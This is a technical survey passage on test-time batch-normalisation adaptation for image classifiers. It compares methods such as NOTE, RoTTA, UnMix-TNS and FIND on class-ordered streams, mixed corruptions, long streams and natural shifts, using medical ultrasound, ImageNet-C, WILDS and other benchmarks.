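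Results on vision transformers, which normally use layer normalisation, fit this finding. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) compared six adaptation methods on ImageNet-C while changing the stream from randomly mixed to nearly sorted by class. None lost more than 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. The most sensitive, T3A, fell from 48.67% to 47.24%, and the paper's own method, QuAR, went from 54.55% to 54.73%. These methods differ from test-batch normalisation in more than the type of layer, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about BN.

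### Liver ultrasound at two hospitals

Patients at two hospitals rarely have the same mix of conditions, and the machines differ too. Vianna and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to detect fatty liver on 7,529 ultrasound images, 84% of them from patients with the disease. The images came from seven machines over nine years, and the labels came from biopsies.

They first changed only the class mix, using test images from the same source as the training images.

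| Healthy / fatty | Unadapted accuracy | Change from test-batch normalisation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% / 100% | 92.2% | −7.8 |
| 16% / 84% (as in training) | 82.3% | +0.8 |
| 50% / 50% | 71.9% | −4.7 |
| 100% / 0% | 51.6% | −29.7 |

The all-healthy batch loses almost 30 points and the all-fatty batch about 8. The decomposition above predicts this asymmetry. The training mean is close to the fatty-liver mean, so a batch of only fatty livers moves it by 16% of the distance between the two class means, while a batch of only healthy livers moves it by 84%.

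They then applied the network to 550 images from another institution, taken with a single machine that was not among the original seven. All 55 patients had obesity, which affects how the ultrasound waves travel, and 69% of the images showed fatty livers. The whole test set formed one batch.

| Healthy / fatty | Unadapted | Test-batch normalisation | Hybrid-TTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% / 69% (actual mix) | 76.5% | 82.1% | 77.4% |
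| 50% / 50% | 65.8% | 72.2% | 74.0% |
| 100% / 0% | 34.6% | 22.7% | 63.6% |
| 0% / 100% | 96.6% | 72.6% | 75.2% |

For the actual mix, plain test-batch normalisation did best. One class's share had fallen only from 84% to 69%, and correcting for the new machine and patients apparently helped more than the label shift hurt. The standard deviation of each method's change in score was about four points, so the lead of test-batch normalisation over Hybrid-TTN is uncertain. With the strongest added speckle noise, a grainy pattern typical of ultrasound, Hybrid-TTN gained 10.5 points and test-batch normalisation gained 5.0.

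The unadapted model classified about two-thirds of the healthy livers as fatty, which partly explains its 96.6% accuracy on batches of only fatty livers. LAME strengthened this tendency, scoring 100% on fatty livers and below 1% on healthy ones.

Vianna and colleagues ranked six methods in every combination of class mix and corruption level, and took each method's median rank. Lower is better.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Ultrasound |
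|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid-TTN | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Unadapted model | 2.0 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Tent | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Test-batch normalisation | 4.5 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| DELTA | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| LAME | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

On CIFAR-10, only Hybrid-TTN ranked above the unadapted model, and on ImageNet only Tent matched it. The ranking is a good reason not to adapt blindly, but it depends heavily on which class mixes were tested. Five of the seven CIFAR-10 mixes were uneven, several of them extremely. DELTA was also at a disadvantage because the experiments gave it only one batch, so it had no earlier batches to average over. On the ultrasound images with their actual class mix, test-batch normalisation beat the unadapted model at every level of added noise.

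## Ordered streams and batches that mix several shifts

A stream can contain every class in its usual proportion and still deliver batches dominated by a few classes. For example, a car's camera films mostly other cars on the motorway, then pedestrians and bicycles in town, so batches of consecutive frames don't match the class mix of the training data, even though the whole drive may. The bias in the batch mean therefore changes from batch to batch and can average out over time.

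Random sampling also fails when one batch contains several shifts. A photo service, for example, may get a noisy picture, a blurred one and a clean one within the same second. Even if the classes are balanced, no single correction suits all the images.

### How benchmarks build an ordered stream

Researchers mostly create ordered streams by rearranging existing test sets. Sorting by class gives the most extreme order. Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) sorted ImageNet-C by class in *NOTE*, so a batch of 64 images contained only two or three of the 1,000 classes.

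For CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C they used Dirichlet sampling, which makes the degree of order adjustable. A Dirichlet distribution generates random shares that add up to 1. One can divide the stream into S slots and draw, for each class, the share of its images that goes into each slot. The concentration parameter c controls how uneven the shares are. On average, the squared shares of a class add up to

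(c + 1) / (S·c + 1)

With ten slots and c = 0.1, the default of Gong and colleagues, the sum is 0.55, about the same as if each class filled just under two slots. At c = 10 the sum is 0.11, so each class is spread over about nine of the ten slots.

Some tests use real sequences instead. Gong and colleagues used KITTI driving scenes with artificial rain, and Tomar, Vray and colleagues (2024), in *Un-Mixing Test-Time Normalization Statistics*, added noise, snow and rain to two video datasets.

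The table gives the error rates that Gong and colleagues measured in 2022 with an 18-layer ResNet, batches of 64 and corruption severity 5. Each cell gives the error rate on the ordered stream first and on the randomly mixed stream second.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 42.3% / 42.3% | 66.6% / 66.6% | 86.1% / 86.1% |
| Test-batch normalisation | 73.4% / 21.6% | 65.0% / 46.6% | 96.9% / 76.0% |
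| Moving average (ONDA) | 63.6% / 21.7% | 49.6% / 46.5% | 89.0% / 75.9% |
| LAME | 36.2% / 44.1% | 63.3% / 68.8% | 82.7% / 86.3% |
| NOTE | 21.1% / 20.1% | 47.0% / 46.4% | 80.6% / 70.3% |

On CIFAR-10-C, test-batch normalisation halves the error when the images arrive in random order and raises it by 31 points when they arrive in class order. A moving average of the test statistics recovers most of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-100-C but only about a fifth of it on CIFAR-10-C. Larger batches also recover some of it because they cover more classes, but the system has to wait longer for each batch to fill.

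The KITTI frames showed the same pattern. The error rate was 12.3% for the unadapted model, 35.4% with test-batch normalisation, 26.3% with the moving average and 10.9% with NOTE. NOTE's lead over the unadapted model is uncertain because NOTE's error had a standard deviation of 3.6 points over three runs.

### NOTE: correcting each image separately

NOTE replaces each BN layer with an instance-aware layer, which starts from the training statistics and corrects them for each image separately. Suppose a channel's grid has L positions, and one image has mean m and variance v over that grid. If the image came from the training distribution and its positions were independent, m would vary around the training mean μ_s with standard deviation σ_s/√L. The variance v would vary around σ_s² with standard deviation σ_s²·√(2/(L − 1)). The layer ignores deviations of up to k times these amounts and corrects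 only for the excess:

μ = μ_s + ψ(m − μ_s; k·σ_s/√L)

σ² = σ_s² + ψ(v − σ_s²; k·σ_s²·√(2/(L − 1)))

Here ψ(x; λ) moves x towards zero by λ, or returns zero if x is within λ of zero. At k = 0 the layer normalises each image using only its own statistics, and at very large k it is an ordinary BN layer with training statistics. Gong and colleagues used k = 4 throughout.

The noisy sensor from earlier moved a channel from mean 2 and standard deviation 1 to mean 5 and standard deviation 2. With an 8-by-8 grid, the layer keeps the training mean for any image whose mean is within 4 × 1/8 = 0.5 of it, such as one with mean 2.3. For a noisy image with mean 5 and variance 4, the layer uses a mean of 4.5 and a variance of 3.29. The normalised activations then have mean 0.28 and standard deviation 1.10, compared with 3 and 2 under the training statistics.

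On a 4-by-4 grid the ignored range doubles to one standard deviation. The method therefore corrects less in late layers, which have small grids and whose channel means carry most of the information about the class. The formula treats positions as independent, so it underestimates how far ordinary images stray from the training mean. The wide range at k = 4 partly compensates for this.

The order of the stream cannot affect this layer, because its calculation for each image uses no other image. Used alone on CIFAR-10-C, it had an error of 24.6% in both orders.

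### NOTE's balanced memory

NOTE also updates the training statistics themselves, using a memory of 64 images chosen to resemble a random sample. Once the memory is full, the rule for a new image depends on its predicted class:

- If other classes have more images in the memory, the new image replaces a random image from the most common class.
- If its class is already the most common, or tied for it, the new image replaces one of its own class with probability m/n, where m is the number of that class in memory and n the number seen so far.

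Suppose a stream contains 500 truck images followed by a run of frog images. The first 64 trucks fill the memory, and the 500th has a 64/500 chance, about 13%, of entering it. Each of the first 32 frogs then replaces a truck, leaving 32 of each. The rule uses predicted labels, so it needs no true ones, but wrong predictions make the balance wrong.

After every 64 test images, NOTE moves its statistics towards those of the memory with a weight of 0.01, and adjusts the affine parameters by entropy minimisation, that is, to make predictions more confident. (The printed update also multiplies the memory's mean by 64/63, a correction that belongs only to the variance.)

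In the 2022 tests on ordered CIFAR-10-C, the error was 27.5% with the balanced memory and ordinary BN layers, and 21.1% with the same memory and instance-aware layers. Balancing by predicted class contributed little. With a memory that sampled evenly over time and ignored class, the error was 20.5% on CIFAR-10-C and 48.2% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 21.1% and 47.0% with balancing. Keeping images from a long stretch of the stream seems to matter more than equalising their predicted classes.

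Gong and colleagues put the instance-aware layers into the network before training it, so NOTE can't simply be added to a classifier already trained with ordinary BN. This may explain NOTE's weaker results in later comparisons.

### RoTTA: slowly moving statistics

RoTTA, which Yuan, Xie and Li introduced in 2023, also keeps a class-balanced memory and moves its BN statistics slowly towards those of the stored images. According to *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, it retrains the network on these images at regular intervals, giving each a weight that depends on how long it has been stored. A second copy of the network, the teacher, supplies the labels for this training.

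In 2024, Tomar and colleagues tested RoTTA's normalisation layer alone on ordered CIFAR-10-C. Its error was 54.3%, compared with 76.0% for test-batch normalisation, 43.5% for the unadapted model and 27.7% for the full method. On ImageNet-C, the layer alone came within about a point of the full method (71.3% against 70.2%). The layer's slow average thus prevents the worst failures, but on CIFAR-10-C it needed the memory and the retraining to beat the unadapted model.

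### UnMix-TNS: several sets of statistics

In UnMix-TNS, Tomar and colleagues' method, each BN layer keeps K sets of statistics, called components, each following a different group of similar images. The method stores no images. When a batch contains only trucks, the components that follow truck-like images change and the others keep their values from earlier in the stream. The average over all components therefore approximates the mean of a well-mixed batch.

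The components start as scattered copies of the training statistics. With ζₖ a random draw from a standard normal distribution and a a constant between 0 and 1, the starting values in each channel are

μₖ = μ_s + σ_s · √(aK/(K − 1)) · ζₖ

σₖ² = (1 − a) · σ_s²

On average, the spread between the component means contributes aσ_s² to the total variance, and the variance within components contributes (1 − a)σ_s². Before any adaptation, the pooled mean and variance therefore match the training statistics in expectation.

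When an image arrives, the layer takes its mean in every channel and computes the cosine similarity sₖ between this list of means and that of component k. It turns the similarities into assignment probabilities, with τ controlling how sharply they favour the closest component:

pₖ = exp(sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

It then mixes the image's mean m into each component in proportion to pₖ, and averages over the components:

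μ = (1/K) · Σₖ [(1 − pₖ) · μₖ + pₖ · m]

The probabilities sum to 1, so m always has a total weight of 1/K. With 10 components, each image contributes a tenth of the mean used to normalise it, whichever component it resembles. The variance combines the mixed variances with the spread between the mixed means, as in the full formula for a blend.

After each batch of B images, every component moves towards the images assigned to it:

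μₖ ← μₖ + (λ/B) · Σᵢ pᵢₖ · (mᵢ − μₖ)

In the two-class example, with centres at −2 and +2, suppose one component has settled on each class. A batch of only negative images leaves the average of the two components at 0, so the classifier keeps its correct boundary. If a new camera adds 3 to every activation and only negative images arrive, the negative component moves to +1 but the positive one stays at +2. Their average stays at 1.5, half of the 3 that the layer should subtract, until positive images arrive.

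In 2024, Tomar and colleagues tested the methods on ordered streams with one corruption at a time, at severity 5. They used a different network for each dataset.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 43.5% | 46.5% | 82.0% |
| Test-batch normalisation | 76.0% | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| α-BN | 44.4% | 50.7% | 75.7% |
| NOTE's layer alone | 29.1% | 55.7% | 85.0% |
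| NOTE | 26.0% | 53.4% | 81.7% |
| RoTTA's layer alone | 54.3% | 44.6% | 71.3% |
| RoTTA | 27.7% | 43.5% | 70.2% |
| UnMix-TNS | 27.0% | 39.2% | 70.6% |

UnMix-TNS beat both the unadapted model and test-batch normalisation on all three datasets, without changing any learned weights. RoTTA also beat both on all three, but it stores images and retrains the network. NOTE did well only on CIFAR-10-C. On CIFAR-100-C it was seven points worse than the unadapted model, whereas Gong and colleagues had measured a gain of about 20 points on that dataset.

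These streams are ordered enough that an image's neighbours indicate much about its class. LAME, which pulls the predictions for similar images together, had an error of 30.6% on CIFAR-10-C by itself and 5.4% when combined with UnMix-TNS. The 5.4% is largely due to the order, since little more than one correct decision is enough to label most of a batch dominated by one class. The error would be higher on a less ordered stream.

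### Several corruptions in one batch

Suppose half the images in a batch are noisy and half are blurred. In a channel with training mean 2 and standard deviation 1, the noise moves the activations to mean 5 and standard deviation 2, and the blur moves them to mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The pooled mean is 3. The pooled variance is the average variance within the two groups, 2.125, plus 4 from the difference between their means, so the pooled standard deviation is 2.47.

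| Images | Normalised with training statistics | Normalised with pooled statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | mean 3, deviation 2 | mean 0.81, deviation 0.81 |
| Blurred | mean −1, deviation 0.5 | mean −0.81, deviation 0.20 |

The noisy images come much closer to the mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 that the next layer was trained on. The blurred images keep most of their offset, and their already weak signal shrinks by more than half.

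The channel means are enough to see when pooling should help. If corruption j shifts a channel's mean by δⱼ and the average shift is δ̄, subtracting the pooled mean leaves an offset of δⱼ − δ̄. When the corruptions are equally common, this lowers the average squared offset by δ̄², so pooling removes the part of the shift that all the corruptions share. If the corruptions push the channel in opposite directions, δ̄ is close to zero and pooling removes almost nothing, but the inflated standard deviation still compresses the activations of every image.

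In 2020, Schneider and colleagues shuffled ImageNet-C so that batches mixed its corruptions, and adaptation lowered the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. That same year, however, Nado and colleagues found that adaptation still helped with up to 19 corruptions at once.

The choice of metric could explain a small disagreement. A change of 0.2 points in error is the net result of gains on some corruptions and losses on others. Because mCE weights the corruptions differently, using it could make the change slightly larger or reverse its sign. Calibration can also improve while accuracy stays the same. But reweighting cannot turn a result near zero into a large gain in accuracy unless the effects on individual corruptions are large and nearly cancel.

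Batch size is a weaker explanation. A larger batch reduces the random error of the batch mean, as it does with a single corruption, but does not remove the offsets δⱼ − δ̄. Batch size could therefore explain the difference only if one of the tests had used very small batches.

The dataset matters more, according to a later experiment that held the metric and batch size fixed. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) mixed images with 15 types of corruption, all at severity 5, in batches of 64 and measured the accuracy of a ResNet-50 and of EfficientViT, a vision transformer with BN layers.

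| Network and method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, unadapted | 57.4% | 28.6% | 25.6% |
| ResNet-50, test-batch normalisation | 62.0% | 32.1% | 18.7% |
| EfficientViT, unadapted | 74.6% | 42.9% | 26.1% |
| EfficientViT, test-batch normalisation | 74.9% | 41.3% | 20.1% |

Adaptation improved the ResNet-50's accuracy by 4.6 points on CIFAR-10-C but reduced it by 6.9 on ImageNet-C. The other network lost about as much on ImageNet-C. Changing the dataset is therefore enough to reverse the effect, and it is the best-supported of the three explanations. It may not fully explain the two results from 2020, because Nado and colleagues trained their own network and severity may also matter. Schneider and colleagues' unadapted error of 61.1% is close to the usual average over all five severities, while Jiang and colleagues used only the highest.

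Mixed batches cause more error when the stream is also ordered by class. When Tomar and colleagues combined class order with mixed corruptions in 2024, the error of test-batch normalisation rose from 81.6% to 94.3% on CIFAR-100-C and from 83.2% to 96.6% on ImageNet-C. UnMix-TNS had error rates of 50.1% and 84.3%, slightly worse than the unadapted model's 46.5% and 82.0%. Tomar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design it mainly for mixed corruptions.

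### FIND: grouping similar images before normalising

Jiang and colleagues' method, FIND, divides each batch into groups of similar images and normalises each group with its own statistics. It regroups the images at every BN layer, so two images can be in the same group in an early layer and in different groups in a later one.

At each layer, FIND computes every image's channel means, as UnMix-TNS does, and links each image to its nearest neighbour in the batch, the other image whose means have the highest cosine similarity to its own. All images connected through a chain of links form a group. For example, if A's nearest neighbour is B, B's is C and C's is B, then A, B and C are in the same group. The links determine the number of groups, so it doesn't have to be chosen in advance. Every group contains at least two images, so a batch of 64 has at most 32 groups.

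Groups this small give noisy statistics and may contain only one or two classes, so FIND blends each group's statistics with the training statistics, giving the group a weight of only α = 0.2. In the example above, grouping the noisy and blurred images separately would remove the variance caused by mixing them, and the blend would then move each group partway to the right correction.

In the 2025 test with 15 corruptions per batch, FIND raised the ResNet-50's accuracy to 71.5% on CIFAR-10-C, 39.8% on CIFAR-100-C and 29.2% on ImageNet-C. With both ResNet-50 and EfficientViT, it beat the unadapted model and test-batch normalisation on all three datasets. Replacing the nearest-neighbour links it uses to form groups with any of seven other clustering methods lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C to between 24.7% and 26.7%, close to the unadapted model's 25.6%.

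A variant divides the batch only in the layers whose statistics, measured over the first few test batches, differ most from their training values. Its accuracy was within about one percentage point of the full version's on each dataset, and slightly higher on ImageNet-C, at 30.3%.

### After the corruption switches

Methods that retain information from earlier images are at a disadvantage when conditions change. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* defines the usual setting as one in which the model receives no signal that a change has occurred. Plain test-batch normalisation does not lag behind the change as a moving average does, because it computes new statistics for every batch.

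Adapting to the wrong shift can be worse than not adapting. Rezaei and Norouzzadeh (2023), in *Dynamic Batch Norm Statistics Update for Natural Robustness*, computed batch-norm statistics on one corruption and used them on the others. Accuracy often fell below the unadapted model's, except between similar corruptions, such as two types of noise.

They then measured directly how much lag hurt performance. Each batch of 16 images had a single corruption, which switched at random after a set number of batches. The network computed its statistics from the last ten batches. They compared this with a method in which a small separate network identifies the corruption from the image's frequency spectrum and retrieves stored statistics for it from a lookup table.

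The running statistics beat the table only when a corruption lasted 32 batches (512 images), and then only for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10-C and for VGG-19 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet-C. The window size plausibly explains this. If a corruption lasts eight batches, the ten-batch window always contains images from before the switch, and on average only 35% of its images come from the current corruption. If a corruption lasts 32 batches, the window contains only images from the current corruption for 22 of them.

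The comparison favours the table, however, because its builders had examples of every corruption in advance. Running statistics can still adapt to an unfamiliar corruption, for which the table has no entry.

The weight w that a moving average gives to each new batch, often called its momentum, decides how long the lag lasts. Suppose a switch moves a channel's mean by δ, and the new corruption lasts for T batches of n independent images. After k batches, the old mean still has a share of (1 − w)ᵏ. For small w, its squared error averaged over the T batches is about δ²/(2wT), while the random error of the moving average is about wσ²/(2n). The total is

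E(w) ≈ δ²/(2wT) + wσ²/(2n)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

w* ≈ (δ/σ) · √(n/T)

For a shift of half a standard deviation and a corruption that lasts for 156 batches of 64 images, w* is about 0.3. But in an ordered stream, the images in a batch are far from independent. If each batch provides only as much information as one independent image, w* falls to 0.04, and it falls further if the same class fills several batches in a row.

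The average therefore needs to be slow when the stream is ordered by class and fast when the corruption changes. No momentum suits a stream whose corruption changes before all the classes have appeared. NOTE uses a slow average, with a weight of 0.01 on each update. After 156 updates, the initial statistics still have 21% of the weight, although NOTE's instance-aware layers correct each new image immediately.

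*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) compares how the normalisation schemes of several methods handle this trade-off on randomly mixed classes. All weight updates were switched off, and the schemes were run on the standard sequence of 15 corruptions repeated 20 times. The table gives accuracy.

| Statistics | CIFAR-10-C, batches of 10 | CIFAR-10-C, batches of 64 | ImageNet-C, batches of 10 | ImageNet-C, batches of 64 |
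|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 56.5% | 56.5% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Test-batch normalisation | 75.1% | 79.1% | 26.9% | 31.4% |
| Moving average, as in AdaContrast | 77.7% | 77.9% | 29.6% | 30.4% |
| RoTTA's layer | 70.7% | 70.7% | 24.2% | 24.2% |

With batches of 10, averaging over earlier batches helped more by reducing random error than it hurt by lagging behind the current corruption. With batches of 64, each batch gave precise enough statistics by itself, and including those from earlier corruptions slightly lowered accuracy. RoTTA's layer, designed for ordered streams, lost several points of accuracy on these well-mixed streams but stayed well above the unadapted model.

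### Long streams

Small errors could build up over months of deployment without showing in a short test. The same 2026 study checked for this by comparing one pass through each benchmark with 20 passes.

With batches of 64, the accuracy of test-batch normalisation hardly changed between one pass and 20, going from 79.2% to 79.1% on CIFAR-10-C and staying at 31.4% on ImageNet-C. It also scored 27.3% on CCC, a sequence of 7.5 million images with changing corruptions, where the unadapted model scored 16.8%. Its accuracy is stable because nothing computed on one batch affects the next.

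Methods that also update the network's weights can collapse on long streams. RoTTA's accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 32.4% after one pass to 13.2% over 20, below the unadapted model. With the weights frozen, its normalisation layer alone averaged 24.2% over the same 20 passes, so the moving statistics did not cause the collapse.

The study also tested whether the teacher network, whose predictions train the student network, should use fixed or adapted statistics. The teacher's weights usually follow the student's slowly, but here they stayed frozen to stop errors from accumulating. The table gives the accuracy of three methods modified this way, over 20 passes with batches of 64.

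| Method with frozen teacher | CIFAR-10-C, fixed statistics | CIFAR-10-C, adapted statistics | ImageNet-C, fixed statistics | ImageNet-C, adapted statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaContrast | 83.2% | 85.4% | 24.8% | 40.4% |
| CoTTA | 49.4% | 68.3% | 17.6% | 35.4% |
| RoTTA | 61.1% | 79.7% | 16.2% | 32.9% |

Adapted statistics also did better on two datasets of natural shifts, ImageNet-R and DomainNet-126, and so gave higher accuracy in all 12 comparisons. Fixing the statistics lowered average accuracy over the four datasets by 5 to 11 points. On ImageNet-C, CoTTA and RoTTA with fixed teacher statistics fell below the unadapted model's accuracy of 18.0%. Freezing the weights and adapting the statistics therefore work well together over long periods when the classes are well mixed.

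The methods modified to use frozen teachers still lost accuracy when the study used Dirichlet sampling to order the long CIFAR-10-C stream more strongly by class, but they remained more accurate than the original versions.

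## Kinds of shift that are corrected, and kinds that are made worse

Even a large, well-mixed batch from a single source doesn't guarantee a gain. In 2021, Burns and Steinhardt adapted the same ResNet-50 to several test sets, using all the images in each. Accuracy rose by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but fell by 2.3 points on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. Neither batch size nor class mix obviously explains the difference, so the remaining explanation is how the images themselves changed.

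### Texture and style

Burns and Steinhardt claim that test-batch normalisation mainly corrects changes in style and in local image statistics (properties visible in any small patch of a picture, such as grain, sharpness, colour and surface texture). They expect little or no benefit for more abstract changes, such as an unusual viewpoint.

Part of the case for AdaBN comes from style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of another picture while keeping its objects in place. *Demystifying neural style transfer* (2017), by four of AdaBN's five authors, showed that matching the BN statistics of the two images is enough to transfer the style. Test-batch normalisation similarly gives the activations of foggy photographs the means and variances of the training activations, while keeping the pattern of high and low values that shows where objects are.

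They also rely on a finding by Geirhos and colleagues (2019) that ImageNet classifiers depend too heavily on texture. If most channels respond to texture, a change of texture changes their statistics a lot. A change of viewpoint may hardly affect them, and normalisation can't correct a change that the statistics don't reflect.

This is an argument by analogy, and Burns and Steinhardt note that few researchers have examined in detail how shifts affect low-level activations.

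Even a change of texture is rarely an exact rescaling and shift, the case that the method undoes completely. Suppose the shifted activation is

z′ = a · z + b + e

where e is a remainder that averages zero and never exceeds r in size. Normalising brings the signal back to its old scale, which multiplies the remainder by roughly 1/a. If blur halves an edge detector's responses and leaves a remainder of 0.1, that remainder becomes about 0.2. Burns and Steinhardt prove that if e is uncorrelated with z, and δ = r/(aσ) is less than 1, the restored activation differs from the original by at most

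2|z|δ + (r/a)(1 + 2δ)

with z measured from its mean. A shift that weakens the signal a lot is therefore harder to undo than one that strengthens it, given the same remainder.

Results for individual corruptions mostly agree with the claim about texture. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) gives these error rates for a 28-layer wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C:

| Corruption | Unadapted | Test-batch normalisation |
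|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 53.0% | 20.8% |
| Zoom blur | 24.4% | 9.2% |
| Pixelation | 28.0% | 12.1% |
| Contrast | 17.4% | 8.5% |
| Snow | 18.1% | 14.2% |
| Elastic distortion | 16.2% | 13.5% |
| JPEG compression | 22.4% | 21.0% |
| Brightness | 6.7% | 6.8% |

Adaptation removes more than half the errors for noise, zoom blur, pixelation and contrast. It helps much less with elastic distortion, which bends the shapes of objects, and with snow, which hides parts of them. Brightness changes cause few errors even without adaptation.

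Adaptation removes only 6% of the errors on JPEG-compressed images, even though compression changes fine, local texture. Compression discards detail, and removes different amounts from smooth and busy parts of a picture, so one correction per channel probably can't make up for it.

### Other versions of ImageNet

Several test sets change ImageNet in other ways. The table gives error rates from 2020 and 2021, for a ResNet-50 except on ImageNet-A.

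| Test set | What differs from ImageNet | Unadapted | Adapted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Artificial corruptions | 61.9% | 53.1% | Burns and Steinhardt |
| Stylized ImageNet | Textures and styles | 92.9% | 89.8% | Burns and Steinhardt |
| ImageNet-R | Artistic renditions of the objects | 63.8% | 59.9% | Schneider and colleagues |
| ObjectNet | Viewpoints and backgrounds | 78.2% | 76.0% | Schneider and colleagues |
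| ImageNet-A | Photographs chosen because a classifier fails on them | 98.20% | 98.13% | Nado and colleagues |
| ImageNetV2 | A new collection of photographs | 36.8% | 39.1% | Burns and Steinhardt |

The order is roughly what the claim about texture predicts, but Stylized ImageNet supports that claim less than it appears to. Burns and Steinhardt report the rise in accuracy from 7.1% to 10.2% as a relative improvement of 43%, compared with 23% on ImageNet-C, but the figure is so large because accuracy started so low. Adaptation removed only about 3% of the errors on Stylized ImageNet, against 14% on ImageNet-C, which is a poor result for a test set that changes almost nothing except texture and style.

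Schneider and colleagues attribute the small gain on ObjectNet to the lack of a systematic shift. Each photograph has its own odd angle and background, so the images don't share one change that new statistics could remove. The gain also almost disappeared on ImageNet-C when the researchers shuffled its corruptions together. The same explanation may apply to Stylized ImageNet, which also alters its images in a variety of ways. So a change probably has to be both low-level and shared by the whole batch for the method to correct much of it.

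ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other renditions, falls somewhere in between. The renditions vary but share some differences from photographs, and adaptation helped the ordinary ResNet-50 only with batches of more than 32 images. On ObjectNet, adaptation helped only with batches of more than about 64 to 128 images, and a network with group normalisation did better without adapting.

The ImageNet-A photographs have little in common except that a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. Schneider and colleagues found that error stayed above 99% after adaptation. Nado and colleagues adapted a DenseNet-121, and its accuracy rose by only 0.07 percentage points. Its expected calibration error fell from 40.7 to 29.0 points, so it was less confident in its wrong predictions.

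A network trained on stylized images should depend less on texture, so if the texture explanation is right, it should gain less from adaptation. In 2020, Schneider and colleagues found this on ImageNet-C, where adaptation lowered mCE by 9.8 points for such a network and by 14.5 for an ordinary one. On ImageNet-R, however, the network trained on stylized images gained slightly more than the ordinary one (4.4 points against 3.9).

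More recent methods have raised accuracy on ImageNet-R further. In 2026, *Tempora* reported an accuracy of 36.2% for an unadapted ResNet-50, the same as in 2020, and 46.0% with the best adaptation method. Most methods in that comparison do more than replace BN statistics, so we can't attribute all of the difference to normalisation.

### Hospitals, laboratories and satellites

WILDS is a collection of datasets whose shifts arise in practice rather than from an image-processing script. The sizes and splits below come from *Test-Time Domain Adaptation by Learning Domain-Aware Batch Normalization* (2023), and the scores come from the 2021 experiments in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*.

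| Dataset | Images | Training sources | Test sources | Score after adaptation | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 455,954 tissue patches | 3 hospitals | 1 hospital | 88.0% | +24.9 |
| RxRx1 | 125,510 cell images | 33 laboratory batches | 14 laboratory batches | 29.4% | −0.3 |
| FMoW | 141,696 satellite images | 55 combinations of region and time | 10 combinations | 51.8% | −1.1 |

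Camelyon17 shows one of the largest gains from the method on any natural shift. Hospitals stain tissue differently before photographing it, which changes the colours of every patch from that hospital. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) supports this reading. Randomly changing the colours of the training images, to imitate differences in staining, raised accuracy on the new hospital from 70.8% to 82.0% without any adaptation. (The two papers trained different networks, so their figures are only roughly comparable.)

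*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) later found the same benefit on Camelyon17. Networks that used only batch statistics were significantly more accurate and better calibrated than those that used training statistics, and their results varied less between runs.

The losses on RxRx1 and FMoW are small, and *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* attributes them to mixed domains. The number of test sources fits that explanation, since Camelyon17 has one, while RxRx1 has 14 and FMoW has 10. Each laboratory batch may well have a consistent look that the method could correct, but pooling 14 of them weakens the correction, as it does with mixed corruptions. In 2025, *Adapt in the Wild* noted more generally that each distribution should ideally have its own BN statistics. Normalising each RxRx1 laboratory batch separately would directly test whether mixing causes the loss.

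FMoW may have a further problem, since regions can differ in what people build as well as in light and season. Camera traps certainly have this kind of problem. The iWildCam dataset in WILDS has 203,029 images from 323 cameras, and Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, found a strong correlation between certain cameras and certain labels. A camera by a river records different animals from one on a hillside, so moving to a new camera changes the class mix along with the scenery, and test-batch normalisation would subtract both.

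One way around this is to adapt the network before deployment and then freeze all its parameters, so that later changes in batch size or class mix can't affect the correction. *Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift* (2022) does this using a few images from the new domain. This would suit a camera fixed to a tree, as long as those images are representative.

### Drawings, office objects and other collections

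In *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran test-batch normalisation on many kinds of shift with the same software, so their results are easier to compare than figures from separate papers. The table gives their error rates. (This is not the Zhao group that proposed DELTA.)

| Test set | Kind of shift | Unadapted | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruption | 44.3% | 27.5% |
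| ImageNet-C | Corruption | 82.4% | 72.3% |
| PACS | Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches | 39.5% | 27.6% |
| OfficeHome | Pictures of office and household objects in several styles | 39.2% | 39.6% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | A new collection of CIFAR-10 photographs | 12.8% | 19.0% |
| ColoredMNIST | Colour paired differently with the digits | 85.6% | 83.9% |
| Waterbirds | Backgrounds paired differently with the birds | 29.1% | 38.1% |

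On PACS, adaptation removes about 30% of the errors, as one would expect for a change of style. But it slightly reduced accuracy on the same dataset in the 2021 tests by You and colleagues, where the unadapted error was 14.7%, compared with 39.5% in the test by Zhao, Liu and colleagues. You and colleagues trained on three of the four styles and tested on the remaining one, and a network trained on three styles probably has less style shift left to remove. *Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift* also reports a loss on PACS when training covers several styles, though with batches of only eight, where estimation error would account for some of the loss.

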